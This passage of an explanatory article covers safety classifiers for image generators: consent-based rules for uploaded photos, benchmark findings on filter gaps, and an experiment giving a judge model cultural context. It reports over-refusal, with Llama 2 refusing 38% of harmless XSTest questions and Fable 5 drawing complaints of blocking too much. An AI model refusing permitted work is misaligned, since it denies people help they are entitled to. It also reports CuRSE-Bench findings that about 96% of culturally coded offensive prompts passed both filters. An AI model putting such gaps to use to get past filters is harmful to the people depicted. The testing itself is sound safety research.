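The risk is also different for people who aren't famous. An image model can draw a president because its training data contained thousands of pictures of presidents. It usually can't draw a particular schoolteacher unless the user uploads a photograph, as people did when they used Grok to undress others. A list of public figures doesn't protect the teacher, but a rule against sexualising anyone in an uploaded photograph protects everybody, and a classifier can apply it without knowing who they are. OpenAI's filters for Images 2.5 examine the uploaded picture and the requested edit together for similar reasons.

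A classifier that judges the request or the result works best when the edit is harmful no matter who the person is. A picture that places a teacher at a rally they did not attend could get them fired, but the same edit is harmless if the teacher wants it as an illustration for their own campaign. A classifier can't tell these cases apart from the picture alone, so the company has to ask for some proof of consent or accept that it will either block harmless edits or allow harmful ones.

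### Familiar words and unfamiliar symbols

A model trained to judge meaning may still react to individual words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, which the researchers attributed to the model overreacting to certain words. Latent Guard and Anthropic's classifiers counter this by training on harmless examples about similar subjects, though the early complaints about Fable 5 show that a company can still set a classifier to block too much.

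Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake and pass a picture that is offensive only to people who know what a symbol means. *CuRSE-Bench* covers everyday scenes of this kind from six world regions, including hand gestures, numbers on clothing and religious objects. It found that about 96% of such prompts passed both a prompt filter and an image filter. The tests used five open image generators, four versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's or Google's filters would perform. In October 2026, however, NewsGuard and the Brennan Center were still getting misleading election pictures from those two companies' current image generators.

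The researchers also tested Llama Guard 4, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It blocked 54% of the culture-specific prompts and 51% of a comparison set whose harm is obvious anywhere. By that measure, it has no cultural blind spot but is a weak filter for image prompts, which it was not designed to judge. The differences between subjects are more informative, as it blocked only 37% of the prompts about religion, where the offence often depends entirely on a symbol.

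Describing the target region's culture to the judge helped. The researchers had a language model rate how harmful each scene was from 0 to 10, with and without a general description of the region's history, religion and taboos. The description raised the average rating of the culture-specific scenes from 6.92 to 7.74 and left the comparison set almost unchanged, so it did not just make the model stricter. For scenes from East Asia, the wrong description was worse than none. The average rating was 7.67 with the East Asian description, 7.45 with no description and 7.16 with the European one. A company using this method would therefore need to know where people will see a picture, but a user who asks for one in English may post it anywhere.
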